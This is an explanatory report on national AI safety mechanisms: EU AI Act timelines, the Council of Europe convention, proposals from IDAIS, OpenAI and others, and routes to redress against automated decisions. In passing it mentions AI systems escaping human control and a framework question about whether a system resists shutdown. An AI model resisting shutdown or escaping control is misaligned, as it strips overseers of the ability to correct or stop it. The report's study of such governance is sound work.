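# National AI safety mechanisms: which ones countries should have, whether the law should require them, and what national AI strategies provide

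## What is a national AI safety mechanism, and what does "mandatory" mean?

A national AI safety mechanism is a standing institution or procedure that does one defined job in keeping artificial intelligence safe within a country. Examples include an office that takes complaints about automated decisions, a government laboratory that tests new AI models, and a rule that a company must tell a regulator when its system has injured someone. Some mechanisms deal with everyday software, such as a program that ranks job applicants. Others deal with general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other firms build into their own products. These mechanisms are especially concerned with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models.

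Governments also publish national AI strategies, which set out goals, spending and plans, often for research and industry as much as for safety. A strategy usually creates no enforceable duties. Many strategies describe mechanisms that nobody has set up yet, so readers can easily mistake planned institutions for existing ones.

### A complaints body and the promise of one

Suppose a welfare office rejects a woman's claim because software gave her a high risk score for fraud. She can take this to a complaints body, which needs staff to read her complaint, the authority to get records from the welfare office and perhaps from the company that sold the software, and some way to act on what it finds.

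The European Union has something like this. People and organisations can submit complaints through an online AI Act Complaint Tool, according to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, lets the Commission's AI Office use its powers in response to a complaint, even before it opens a formal investigation. Its officials can order a company to give them access to an AI system and explain it. They can also enter business premises and copy records, and the Office can fine a company that has broken the rules. The regulation says the Office "may" use these powers, so a complaint does not by itself oblige it to act. The Office also supervises only certain systems, and the woman with the fraud score would most likely have to turn to an authority in her own country.

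South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy for comment on 10 April 2026. The draft provided for several new watchdogs, including a dedicated commission and a special insurance fund, as Semafor reported in *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026). The responsible department called the draft "a point of departure" in a notice that UCT Libraries reproduced in *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026). Journalists then discovered that several of its academic references were fictitious. The minister announced in April that he was withdrawing the draft, and a gazette notice of 12 June made the withdrawal official, ITWeb reported. Even if the government had adopted the policy, nobody could have complained to the commission until the state had separately hired its staff and given it powers.

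Kenya has the same gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that Kenya's national strategy commits the government to a channel for reporting AI incidents, but that the government has not yet set one up.

### Three meanings of "mandatory"

"Mandatory" can mean any of three things. A treaty may oblige the country to have the mechanism, a domestic statute may create the body and give it powers, or companies and public agencies may be required to comply with the mechanism. The duty falls on a different party in each case, and a country can have one of these without the others.

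EU member states are an example of countries that must have a mechanism but were late in building it. The AI Act is an EU regulation, not a treaty, but it similarly requires states to set something up under a rule made above the national level. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2025 as the deadline for member states to designate their national authorities and adopt laws on penalties. Almost a year later, in the recitals of the amending regulation, the EU's legislators listed the delayed national arrangements among the reasons why compliance was more burdensome than expected. During the delay, states were still legally required to have an authority, but a citizen looking for one may not have found it.

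The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Schwab and colleagues describe it as the only binding international treaty on AI. It covers AI systems in general, and the eight jurisdictions in their survey that negotiated or signed it took on no duty aimed specifically at general-purpose models by doing so.

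Japan shows that a law can involve little compulsion. Its 2025 AI Promotion Act relies on guidance, information requests and public disclosure, and sets no penalties, such as fines, for the private sector (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). The government may, however, say publicly that a company has ignored its guidance.

State agencies in New South Wales, Australia, must use the government's AI Assessment Framework, which includes a question about whether anyone can shut a system down without the system resisting. The requirement is binding, but it comes from a circular, an administrative instruction to agencies, rather than an act of parliament.

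The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute has none of the three. Its staff test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, but it has no statutory mandate, and companies choose which models to submit. It is still a working mechanism. Kenya's proposed AI commissioner would have enforcement powers, but as of July 2026 the office existed only in a bill before a parliamentary committee.

So saying that a country "has a mandatory mechanism" leaves out most of what a reader would want to know. The woman with the fraud score gains little from her government's treaty obligations until somebody has the power to reopen her case and the welfare office has to obey their decision.

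### The ladder from strategy to binding law

The documents a country uses to govern AI differ in legal force. A strategy has the least. Soft law has more, and consists of official guidance, codes and standards that no court enforces directly. Binding law has the most. It consists of statutes and the regulations that ministers or agencies make under them, and an authority or a court can enforce the duties it imposes.

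A bill does not make a mechanism mandatory until a legislature passes it, however strict its wording. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria all have bills that would impose mandatory duties on AI companies, but none had passed by the end of July 2026.

Even a binding statute may not fully define what it covers. South Korea's Framework Act on AI exempts systems that their makers develop and use solely for national defence or security, but leaves the definition of that exemption to a presidential decree.

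A high rung doesn't guarantee much content. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that voluntary guidance can explain a practice in more detail than binding legislation does and still carry no penalty, while a strategy can provide funding without giving anyone rights. They therefore compare countries by their whole policy portfolio of laws, guidance, strategies and institutions. The United States, for example, has no comprehensive federal AI statute, but someone who looked only for one would miss the powers of existing agencies, the conditions on federal purchasing and a good deal of state law.

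Measures with less legal force are also easier to undo. The US government revoked its main executive order on AI safety in January 2025 without having to repeal a statute, and the South African minister withdrew his draft in a brief notice.

A document's legal form is an imperfect guide to how people respond to it. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates has issued a guidance note on AI that is formally soft law, but a bank that disregards it risks its licence. In Japan, an expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed said that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The survey therefore records a document's legal status separately from the strength of its wording, and treats a "should" as enforceable soft law when it comes from a body with enforcement powers. A mildly worded sentence from a banking supervisor can thus carry more weight than a "must" in a document that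 nobody enforces. This seems right, but it means that readers cannot tell how binding a document is from its title and wording alone.

### Developers, deployers, and whom a rule can reach

A developer builds an AI model, and a deployer uses an AI system in its own work. When a bank answers customers with a chatbot that runs on an American laboratory's model, the laboratory is the developer and the bank is the deployer. Often a third firm has turned the model into a product. EU law uses the term "provider" for whoever places the model or system on the market.

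The difference between a model and a system determines who has a duty. A developer sets a model's parameters in training, and a system is that model plus the other components that make it usable. If a bank uses a system to assess loan applications, a duty to test the model for help with biological weapons before release can only sensibly fall on the developer, since the bank has no access to the training and no say in it. A duty to have a human review every refused loan falls on the bank, and the developer may never hear of it. The distinction also affects timing, because a regulator can have a model's capabilities tested before release, whereas a ban on a particular use takes effect, in practice, after someone has misused the system.

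Neither kind of rule can replace the other. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce it depends on the training data and safety measures its developer chooses in one country, but people may then generate it anywhere the model is available.

The EU's newest prohibition, on AI that generates such material or sexual images of people without their consent, is an example of a law that divides a duty between providers and deployers. It took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Providers may not market a system that is intended to generate this content, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards when such output is foreseeable and reproducible. Deployers may not use any system to generate it, even a lawful general-purpose one. The ban covers systems and their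 use, and the recitals state that it should not stop providers from developing the underlying technical capability to generate images.

### The EU AI Act as it stands in December 2026

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems into four tiers, which the European Commission sets out as follows. Nine practices are illegal, social scoring among them. High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people for credit, are legal if their providers assess the risks, keep logs, document the system and provide for human oversight. A transparency tier covers things like chatbots and deepfakes, where the main duty is to tell people what they are dealing with. Everything else, spam filters for instance, attracts no new rules. Alongside the tiers, the Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, with heavier ones for models that carry "systemic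 risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 computing operations in training. The AI Office enforces the duties on models, and national authorities enforce most of the rest. Regulation 2026/1744 shifted that boundary: the AI Office now has sole charge of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions for police and courts among others, and of systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules, which leaves this timetable:

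| Part of the Act | Applies from | In application in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Yes; the AI Office can enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Yes; older systems that generate synthetic content had until 2 December 2026 to mark it |
| Ninth prohibition (non-consensual intimate images, child sexual abuse material) | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
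| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and education | 2 December 2027 | No |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2028 | No |

For now, then, the Act binds the companies that build large models much more than the employers and offices that use AI to make decisions about people. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have even longer to comply, until 2 August 2030, if they were on the market before the new rules start and their design does not change significantly.

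### A survey of twenty jurisdictions

The fullest comparison of national rules on general-purpose AI is the August 2026 working paper by Schwab and colleagues at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce and The Future Society. It covers twenty "AI middle powers", which are jurisdictions that matter as markets or regulators but host no frontier developer. The paper sets the threshold for a frontier developer at 10^26 operations of training computation, the figure in California's frontier AI law. France and Canada are included because Mistral AI and Cohere are estimated to fall below that threshold. The twenty jurisdictions are the EU and nineteen others: France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom in Europe; Canada, Brazil, Chile and Peru in the Americas; Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa; Israel and the United Arab Emirates; and India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Australia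 in Asia and the Pacific. The definition excludes the United States and China, so the paper does not cover US state laws.

The researchers looked for four things in each place:

- duties to assess risks on the scale of a sector or a society
- evaluation of models and systems, and verification of claims about them
- prohibitions, together with any monitoring that would catch a breach
- duties to report serious incidents

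A law, guideline, strategy or bill counted only if it defined general-purpose AI (or a recognised kind of it, such as generative AI) or contained provisions aimed at its specific risks. At the cutoff of 30 July 2026, the count was 101 instruments and 382 provisions. The amended AI Act had entered into force on 27 July, and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers over models on 2 August.

Schwab and colleagues recorded an absence only after they had searched gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators, and had checked the result with an outside expert. This is the most useful part of the design, because most trackers list only what a country has, so a blank may just mean that nobody looked. The researchers recorded 205 absences. They found no mechanism in South Africa in any of the four areas, because the only candidate was a draft it had withdrawn. They accept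 that a better search might overturn some of these findings.

The totals include provisions that impose no duty, such as Kenya's promised reporting channel. Because the researchers made one record for each section of a document, the totals measure how much governments have written, not how strictly the text binds. The paper's main finding is that the first does not indicate the second. The researchers based their criteria partly on the AI Act, which favours the EU. The data exclude defence and duties to report near misses. Language models helped to extract most of the records, and a researcher checked each one against the original text.

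The four areas also exclude complaints and compensation, a more important omission for cases like that of the woman with the fraud score. A country with an excellent complaints body could still appear to have no mechanisms in this data. Prabhakar and colleagues do examine protections for affected people, but they cover only eight jurisdictions, including the United States and China. Like Schwab and colleagues, they assess what governments have put in writing, not whether anyone enforces it.

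## Which mechanisms have been proposed as a minimum for every country?

Governments have no agreed list of the AI safety mechanisms that every country should have. Several organisations and researchers have proposed lists, and these differ mainly because their authors have different harms in mind. People who work on human rights think of cases like the rejected welfare claim, and ask for ways to contest a decision. People who worry about catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control, ask for ways to notice the danger early and stop it. Most of what they want falls under five functions:

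- redress and compensation: a person whom AI has harmed can have a decision reviewed or recover the loss
- incident reporting: an authority learns when a system has caused serious harm
- independent testing: someone other than the developer checks what a system can do
- duties on developers: developers have to assess risks, publish safety information or secure their models
- power to intervene: an authority can restrict, suspend or ban a system

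### The Framework Convention on AI

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention comes closest to a legal minimum, because it binds the states that ratify it. It is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it describes the results a state must achieve more than the institutions it must build (Council of Europe, 2024).

Article 14 requires that people have "accessible and effective remedies" when the use of AI violates their human rights. Someone has to document the system and give the records to the bodies entitled to see them. The person affected needs enough information to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed", and an effective way to complain to an authority. The woman with the fraud score, for example, would be able to find out enough about the score to argue against it and would have somewhere to send her complaint. The article does not mention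 compensation. It also applies only as far as a state's other international obligations already require remedies, so it adds detail to existing rights rather than creating new ones.

Article 15 of the treaty requires procedural safeguards where a system significantly affects human rights. The treaty leaves their content to existing law, but its explanatory report gives the example of a human reviewing the decision before or after it takes effect (Council of Europe, 2024). Each state judges for itself which effects are significant. A government that wanted to exempt its welfare offices could try to argue that a risk score has no significant effect because it only informs a decision.

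Under Article 26, each state must establish or designate at least one oversight body that is independent and has the powers, expertise and resources it needs. According to the explanatory report, states can extend the work of existing bodies, such as a data protection authority or a human rights institution, and even a unit inside a government body can be independent enough.

The treaty is weaker on safety in the narrower sense. Article 16 requires states to have measures to manage risk, including monitoring, documentation and, "where appropriate", testing before first use. States must also assess whether certain uses need a ban or a moratorium, but they may conclude that none does. No article requires companies to report incidents to an authority.

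The treaty has large exemptions. It does not cover national defence at all, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although other human rights law still binds them there. It also does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. This last exemption matters a good deal for catastrophic risk because it covers much of the period in which a laboratory trains a model and first finds out what it can do.

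The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to contractors acting for them, but for other private actors a state must only "address" the risks and declare how it will do so. Norway has declared that it will apply the same principles to companies, while Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures", according to the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Under the explanatory report, which is not an authoritative interpretation, voluntary measures are one way to meet this duty. A state that ratifies the treaty could therefore probably comply by sending guidance to its banks and employers. The EU declared that it would apply the treaty to companies through the AI Act, but the Act's high-risk rules have been postponed, so part of what the EU promised does not yet apply.

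The treaty is also not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states. If the last required ratification arrived in December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027.

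Most countries cannot join the treaty yet. Only Council of Europe members, the EU and the eleven other states that took part in the negotiations, such as Japan and Peru, may sign it. Other countries, such as Kenya and India, can join only once the treaty is in force and its parties unanimously agree to invite them.

The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence on 23 November 2021. It has a much wider reach than the Framework Convention. It asks governments to ensure that harm caused by AI is investigated and redressed, and to provide for oversight, impact assessment and audits. The Convention addresses much the same concerns, but the Recommendation creates no enforceable duty.

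### Proposals aimed at catastrophe

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had called for a pause in training the most powerful models, proposed an early list in April 2023. It included third-party audits, controls on access to computing power, national AI agencies and liability for harm caused by AI. Most later proposals also include audits and agencies, but fewer include liability.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together scientists from China and Western countries. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) is about loss of human control and malicious use on a scale that could threaten all of humanity. Its first request is that states develop domestic authorities able to detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks. These authorities would commit to four things:

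- model registration, so that the authority knows which advanced models exist
- incident reporting
- tripwires, which are warning signs agreed in advance that set off a response
- contingency plans, which lay down what the response will be

Under the statement, an international body would make sure that states adopted a "minimal set" of such measures, which makes it one of the few proposals on catastrophic risk that address every country.

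IDAIS also wants developers to satisfy their national authority before they deploy a model. A model below an early-warning threshold, a level of capability that suggests danger is near, would need only limited testing. For a model above the threshold, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. The signatories want states to mandate regular testing and independent audits before deployment, but say only that states "could" require independent experts to approve the safety case before training or deployment continues.

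The signatories themselves write that the science needed to control such systems does not exist yet. If so, no developer could honestly produce the safety case today, and a state that required it would in effect ban models above the threshold. Some signatories may want that, but it is a much bigger step than setting up an office.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) starts from the same uncertainty but argues that governments should avoid most restrictions for now and spend very heavily on being able to regulate later. Winter and Bullock say that nobody knows what very capable AI will do, and that recruiting experts, building secure channels for information and drafting flexible legal powers all take years. In their view, a government that waits until the danger is obvious will start too late and may regulate clumsily in a panic.

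Winter and Bullock propose that companies publish some safety information and report the more sensitive details to a government agency. Once that worked, independent auditors would check whether companies' safety policies were adequate and whether the companies followed them. Employees who told the government about serious dangers would be protected from dismissal. Government testing bodies would get a permanent legal basis, more money, and more experts than their current work requires. Most of this needs legislation, although the proposed security standards for laboratories would be voluntary. Winter and Bullock write about the United States and the EU and do not propose a minimum for every country, but they present the measures as sensible for anyone who thinks AI could change society as much as the industrial revolution did.

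They describe the burden on companies as tiny. They estimate that a reporting rule the US government proposed and then abandoned would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. This somewhat understates the work, because the email would have had to include safety test results and details of security measures, but a careful developer should already have these.

Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out wider emergency powers. They cite the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which they believe the government used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime against a domestic company over its position in a contract negotiation. A government might need the same powers in a real emergency, but Winter and Bullock conclude that it is safer to build up knowledge and staff, which are harder to abuse, and to leave drastic action to the politicians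 in office when an emergency happens.

I find one thing hard to square here.

 

The essay also stresses how slowly the US Congress works, since it passed only 27 bills into law in 2023. A plan that relies on the legislature to act quickly in an emergency has to account for that too.

Some lists are for a single country. Australia's government has proposed ten guardrails for its own territory, and OpenAI, a frontier developer, has published a blueprint for US federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The blueprint lists seven items that a national framework should contain "at a minimum". Companies would evaluate their models for severe risks, publish safety frameworks, hire an independent auditor every year, report critical safety incidents and protect unreleased models from theft. Employees who raised concerns would be protected from retaliation, and companies that broke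 the rules would face enforceable consequences. The harms the blueprint covers are cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, loss of control, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

OpenAI also proposes requiring a government test of the most capable models before release, once the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, has the staff for it. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. The proposed federal law would replace state laws on the same risks.

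Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reviewed the blueprint line by line in a commentary with the same title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). Khan found that the blueprint does not define its most important terms. Model evaluation duties, whistleblower protection and company liability all depend on the term "severe risk", so an employee who reported a danger could not be sure that the law protected her. "Critical safety incident" may be no easier to define. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the United States still had no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

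A short blueprint can reasonably leave definitions to whoever drafts the bill, and OpenAI presents its recommendations as guiding principles. Khan's point about timing is harder to answer. Congress could cancel the state laws in a day, but the federal system needs test methods and qualified auditors that don't exist yet and will take years to develop. Until then, the country could have neither the state laws nor a working federal system. The deadline rule has a similar flaw, since the test would bind companies least when CAISI was busiest.

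Developers disagree about the government's power to intervene. Khan notes that eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a testing regime in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

### Where the lists overlap

| | Framework Convention | IDAIS | Winter and Bullock | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms in view | Violations of human rights, damage to democracy and the rule of law | Loss of control, catastrophic misuse | Dangers to public safety and national security | Cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, loss of control, recursive self-improvement |
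| Redress and compensation | Remedies, complaints, information for contesting decisions | None | None | Liability for severe harms, with no legal standard given |
| Incident reporting | Monitoring and documentation only | Yes | Yes, to a government agency | Yes, for deployed models |
| Independent testing | Testing "where appropriate"; independence optional | Audits before deployment | Government and third-party tests, later audits | Government test before release, annual audits |
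| Duties on developers | Each state chooses | Registration, testing, safety cases | Publishing and reporting safety information | Risk evaluation, publication, security |
| Power to intervene | States must consider bans on some uses | Expert approval possible above a threshold | No wider emergency powers | Penalties for breaches, but no power to block a release |
| Legal form | Treaty, partly open to voluntary measures | Law for testing and audits | Law for most items | Federal law |

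All four proposals call for some form of testing and for a public body with expert staff. Such a body is not one of the five functions because it has to exist before they can be carried out. The Framework Convention calls for oversight bodies, IDAIS calls for domestic authorities, and both American proposals call for a stronger CAISI. One office need not do all of this work. A human rights institution that can judge whether a hiring program discriminates will rarely have anyone who can test a model's knowledge of viruses.

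The three catastrophe lists leave out people harmed by everyday uses of AI. A country could adopt every measure in them, and the woman with the fraud score would still have nowhere to complain. The lists also concentrate on developers, whereas the welfare office that relied on her score is a deployer. Khan observes that OpenAI's idea of safety omits privacy, discrimination and fraud, which drive most AI regulation, and calls this narrow scope both defensible and convenient for the company. It is defensible because a law that covers few risks is easier to administer. But this scope centres on the two risks nobody can yet measure, loss of control and recursive self-improvement.

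The Framework Convention has the opposite gap. A state could comply with it fully and still never learn that a laboratory had lost control of a model during development. The convention is also weak in places on its own subject, since a right to complain does little for someone who needs money after losing a home because of a wrong decision.

Both American proposals include whistleblower protection. It fits best under incident reporting, because it gives an authority another way to find out what happened when a company does not report an incident.

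### What "minimum" could mean

Neither IDAIS nor OpenAI explains what makes a measure part of the minimum. The criterion could be that a country needs the measure whatever the risk turns out to be, that any state can afford it, or that other measures do not work without it.

Incident reporting and the power to intervene are useful whatever the risk. An authority needs to hear about a faulty benefits program as much as about an escaped model, and someone must be able to order a halt to either. Testing is also useful for every risk, although a test for bias has little in common with a test for whether a model helps with weapons. Redress matters for every harm that leaves survivors with losses, including a large cyberattack, but for the worst outcomes, such as loss of control, Khan writes that liability "does not undo the event". Duties on developers help least in everyday cases, where the harm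 often comes from how a deployer used the system.

The mechanisms rank differently by cost. Redress is fairly cheap if existing bodies take the complaints, as the explanatory report allows. Requiring companies to report incidents costs the state little beyond paying someone to read the reports, though investigating them costs more. Writing duties for developers into law is also cheap, but enforcing them against a foreign company may be expensive. Testing frontier models is clearly too expensive to be a minimum for every country. According to Khan, a draft bill in the US House of Representatives implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, and even that may not be enough to attract experts whom companies pay far more. Small states may not need such a laboratory at all. The power to intervene needs little money, but it carries the risk of abuse that worries Winter and Bullock, which is likely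 to be highest where courts and parliaments are weak.

If "minimum" means the mechanisms a country needs first, those that provide information matter most. Khan calls measurement the "keystone dependency" because audits, thresholds and safety reports all presuppose a way to tell how dangerous a model is. Testing therefore belongs in the minimum, even though most states cannot afford to do it themselves. So does incident reporting, since an authority that knows nothing about past failures has little basis for making new rules or issuing an order to stop. Redress more often depends on other mechanisms than supports them; under Article 14, a person needs the records to complain effectively. The power to intervene can come after testing and reporting, but probably not long after, because companies have less reason to report honestly to an office that cannot act on what it learns.

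Incident reporting is the only function that does well on all three criteria, if the state starts with a simple system for receiving reports. It is also the one function that the Framework Convention does not require of companies.

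## How can a person challenge a harmful AI decision?

Even where the law promises redress, the woman with the fraud score gets her benefit only if she learns that software played a part in the refusal, finds a body that will hear her, gets the evidence, and obtains a decision that the welfare office carries out. People who never learn that software was involved don't complain about it, so complaint statistics leave them out.

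### Learning that AI was involved

Pittsburgh began using a predictive policing algorithm in February 2017, but the public did not learn of it until October 2018, from a paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. During those twenty months, even a good complaints office would not have helped the people the algorithm affected, because they did not know about it.

A person can also know about a decision without recognising the harm. iTutorGroup, which hired English tutors online, set its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. It rejected more than 200 qualified applicants in the United States, and each saw only an ordinary rejection. The pattern was discovered because one applicant reapplied with a later date of birth and got an interview. Proving discrimination usually requires evidence of how the software treated other people, which an applicant normally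 cannot see.

The obvious remedy is to make organisations tell people when AI makes, or helps make, decisions about them. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will require this for high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed this duty to December 2027.

### Finding a body that will hear the complaint

The woman can complain to the office that refused her, to a regulator or an ombudsman, or to a court. An ombudsman is an independent official who deals with complaints outside the courts.

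| | Courts and tribunals | Regulators and ombudsmen | The organisation's own process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the person | Often high, though some benefit tribunals are free | Usually none | Usually none |
| Speed | Months to years | Often months | Days to weeks, if anybody answers |
| Powers | Binding orders, sometimes compensation | Regulators can often give orders and impose fines; many ombudsmen can only recommend | Can reverse its own decision at once |
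| Independence | High | Usually high | None |

Most people start by complaining to the organisation that made the decision. Its staff can correct a mistake the same day, but they may have little reason to look for one. In 2019 customers alleged that the Apple Card gave women lower credit limits than men with similar finances, and one customer wrote that "no appeal worked". New York's financial regulator investigated and found no unlawful discrimination, although it criticised how the bank had dealt with customers. Customers needed an outside body to get a proper answer, even though the algorithm had treated them lawfully. Some organisations deny the problem. When an Instagram user described a troubling exchange with a chatbot run by the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, one of its vice-presidents accused the user of lying and later had to retract the accusation.

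Regulators can help people who never complained. In 2020 Finland's National Bureau of Investigation used facial recognition software from Clearview AI to look for possible victims of child sexual abuse, without proper limits on how long Clearview could store the data. The police reported a data breach in 2021. Finland's data protection regulator, called the ombudsman, ordered the police to inform the victims and to ask Clearview to erase the data.

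In the EU, it can be hard to tell which regulator to approach. According to the Future of Life Institute, by 17 June 2026 nine member states had designated both of the authorities that the AI Act requires, twelve had partly done so and six had designated none. However, the law firm CMS, in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, writes that member states did notify their lists. The two sources may use different dates or definitions of a designation. Either way, a person with a complaint may find no authority in one country and dozens in another.

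The AI Office's online form won't help her much, since the Office probably does not supervise the welfare system. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that the form is also not for breaches of national law or other EU laws, although the Office may forward a misdirected complaint.

Several researchers have proposed a single place to take complaints about AI. *Regulating AI in the UK* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023) suggested an AI ombudsman, who would help people with complaints, direct them to the right regulator, and tell the government which harms people were suffering and whether they obtained redress. A country could create a new office for this or train the staff of its existing ombudsmen. Training is cheaper and keeps the knowledge of banking or health care that many disputes require. A new office would be easier to find and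 would see complaints from every sector, so it might notice that the same faulty product was causing trouble in hospitals and in housing offices.

### Getting the evidence

Houston's school district rated its teachers with software from the SAS Institute, and those with poor ratings could lose their jobs. SAS treated the algorithm as a trade secret, so teachers who suspected a mistake could not check. They sued, and in 2017 a federal judge let their due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to verify their scores. The district then settled.

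Disclosing the algorithm would not always have been enough. A model that has learned from data contains no list of rules that a claimant could read and dispute, and its developers may struggle to explain why it produced a given score. Responsibility is also spread across several organisations. The welfare office knows what its official did with the score, a software firm knows how it built the product, and another company may have trained the underlying model. Each can blame the others, which lawyers and philosophers call the "problem of many hands".

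Too much detail can also confuse people. The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed in 2020 that a patient who wants to contest an AI diagnosis needs to know what data the system used, what biases it may have, how well it performs, and how the work was divided between the system and the doctors. The welfare claimant similarly needs to know which facts about her raised the score, whether they were correct, how often the system is wrong about people like her, and whether the official looked at anything else.

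An equality body may be able to get documents that a person challenging an AI decision cannot. The regulation amending the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets national bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain records kept under the Act through the market surveillance authority. That authority must request them from the provider or deployer where necessary. This only helps if the records exist, and most of the duties to keep records on high-risk systems do not yet apply.

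### Obtaining a decision and having it carried out

A successful complaint can lead to a corrected decision, compensation, an apology, or a promise to stop using the system, but none of these fully undoes the harm. In 2020 the UK's exam authorities withdrew grades that an algorithm had helped to assign and went back to teachers' assessments, but this could not restore the opportunities that some students had already lost.

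A review is also of little use if the reviewer only looks at the same score again. *A People-Centered Justice Approach to Implementing AI Governance* (Edwards and Cram, 2026) recommends that governments forbid fully automated decisions where people's rights are at stake and give qualified reviewers the authority to reverse the system's output. It also recommends independent oversight bodies that can demand documents, pause a system during an investigation and publish their findings. Ombudsmen can often get documents and publish reports, but far fewer can pause a system. Without that power, the welfare office can keep using the system to score other claimants while one claimant's case is in dispute.

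People get tired, too. Sara Ahmed, a scholar who studied formal complaints, wrote, "You end up having to complain about how your complaint is handled."

### What the law provides in December 2026

The strongest right in Europe comes from data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, protects people from decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises them. In the first two cases, the person can demand that a human step in, give their view and contest the decision. In the third, which would usually apply to a welfare office, the law must contain suitable safeguards.

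The word "solely" could have let organisations avoid the article by having someone sign off on the computer's result. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in December 2023. A German lender had refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied scores and the lender made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a fraud score that a welfare official relies on heavily. The ruling came more than three years after the regional data protection authority had declined to act on the loan applicant's complaint.

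The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In 2021 an Amsterdam court ordered the taxi platform Ola to explain an automated system that imposed deductions on its drivers. In February 2025 the Court of Justice said more about what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth about €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had assessed her credit, had to explain which of her data it used and how, in terms she could understand, and a mathematical formula was not enough. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to show the material to the court or the data protection authority, which would decide how much she could see.

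The AI Act adds two rights. One, under Article 85, lets any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules on AI products. The law firm Steptoe's guide *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that the complainant needs no personal stake. The authority must take the complaint into account and follow its own procedures, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*. But the article does not require it to investigate, answer by a certain date or reopen the decision about the complainant. People can complain only about breaches of rules that already apply, which do not yet include the high-risk rules for welfare systems.

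Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them on the basis of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and they must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then require the deployer to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but they are not entitled to a new decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also covers decisions that a human made with the system's help.

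It is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It took effect with most of the Act on 2 August 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the amending regulation did not change that date. However, the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify welfare, hiring and credit systems as high-risk do not start until 2 December 2027. A claimant could argue that the Act already lists these uses in an annex. The welfare office would reply that no such system is legally high-risk yet, and it would probably have the better argument. If its system was on the market before the high-risk rules start and does not change significantly, the office may not owe the claimant an explanation until August 2030.

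The UK government's 2023 white paper on AI includes a principle of contestability and redress, under which people should, where appropriate, be able to "contest an AI decision or outcome that is harmful". The principle has no legal force of its own, because the government asked existing regulators to apply it. According to BusinessCloud, the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that this would leave gaps in areas such as policing and central government, and that people would lack a viable route to redress. When the government issued guidance to regulators in February 2024, it had fewer standards and examples to cite for this principle than for the others.

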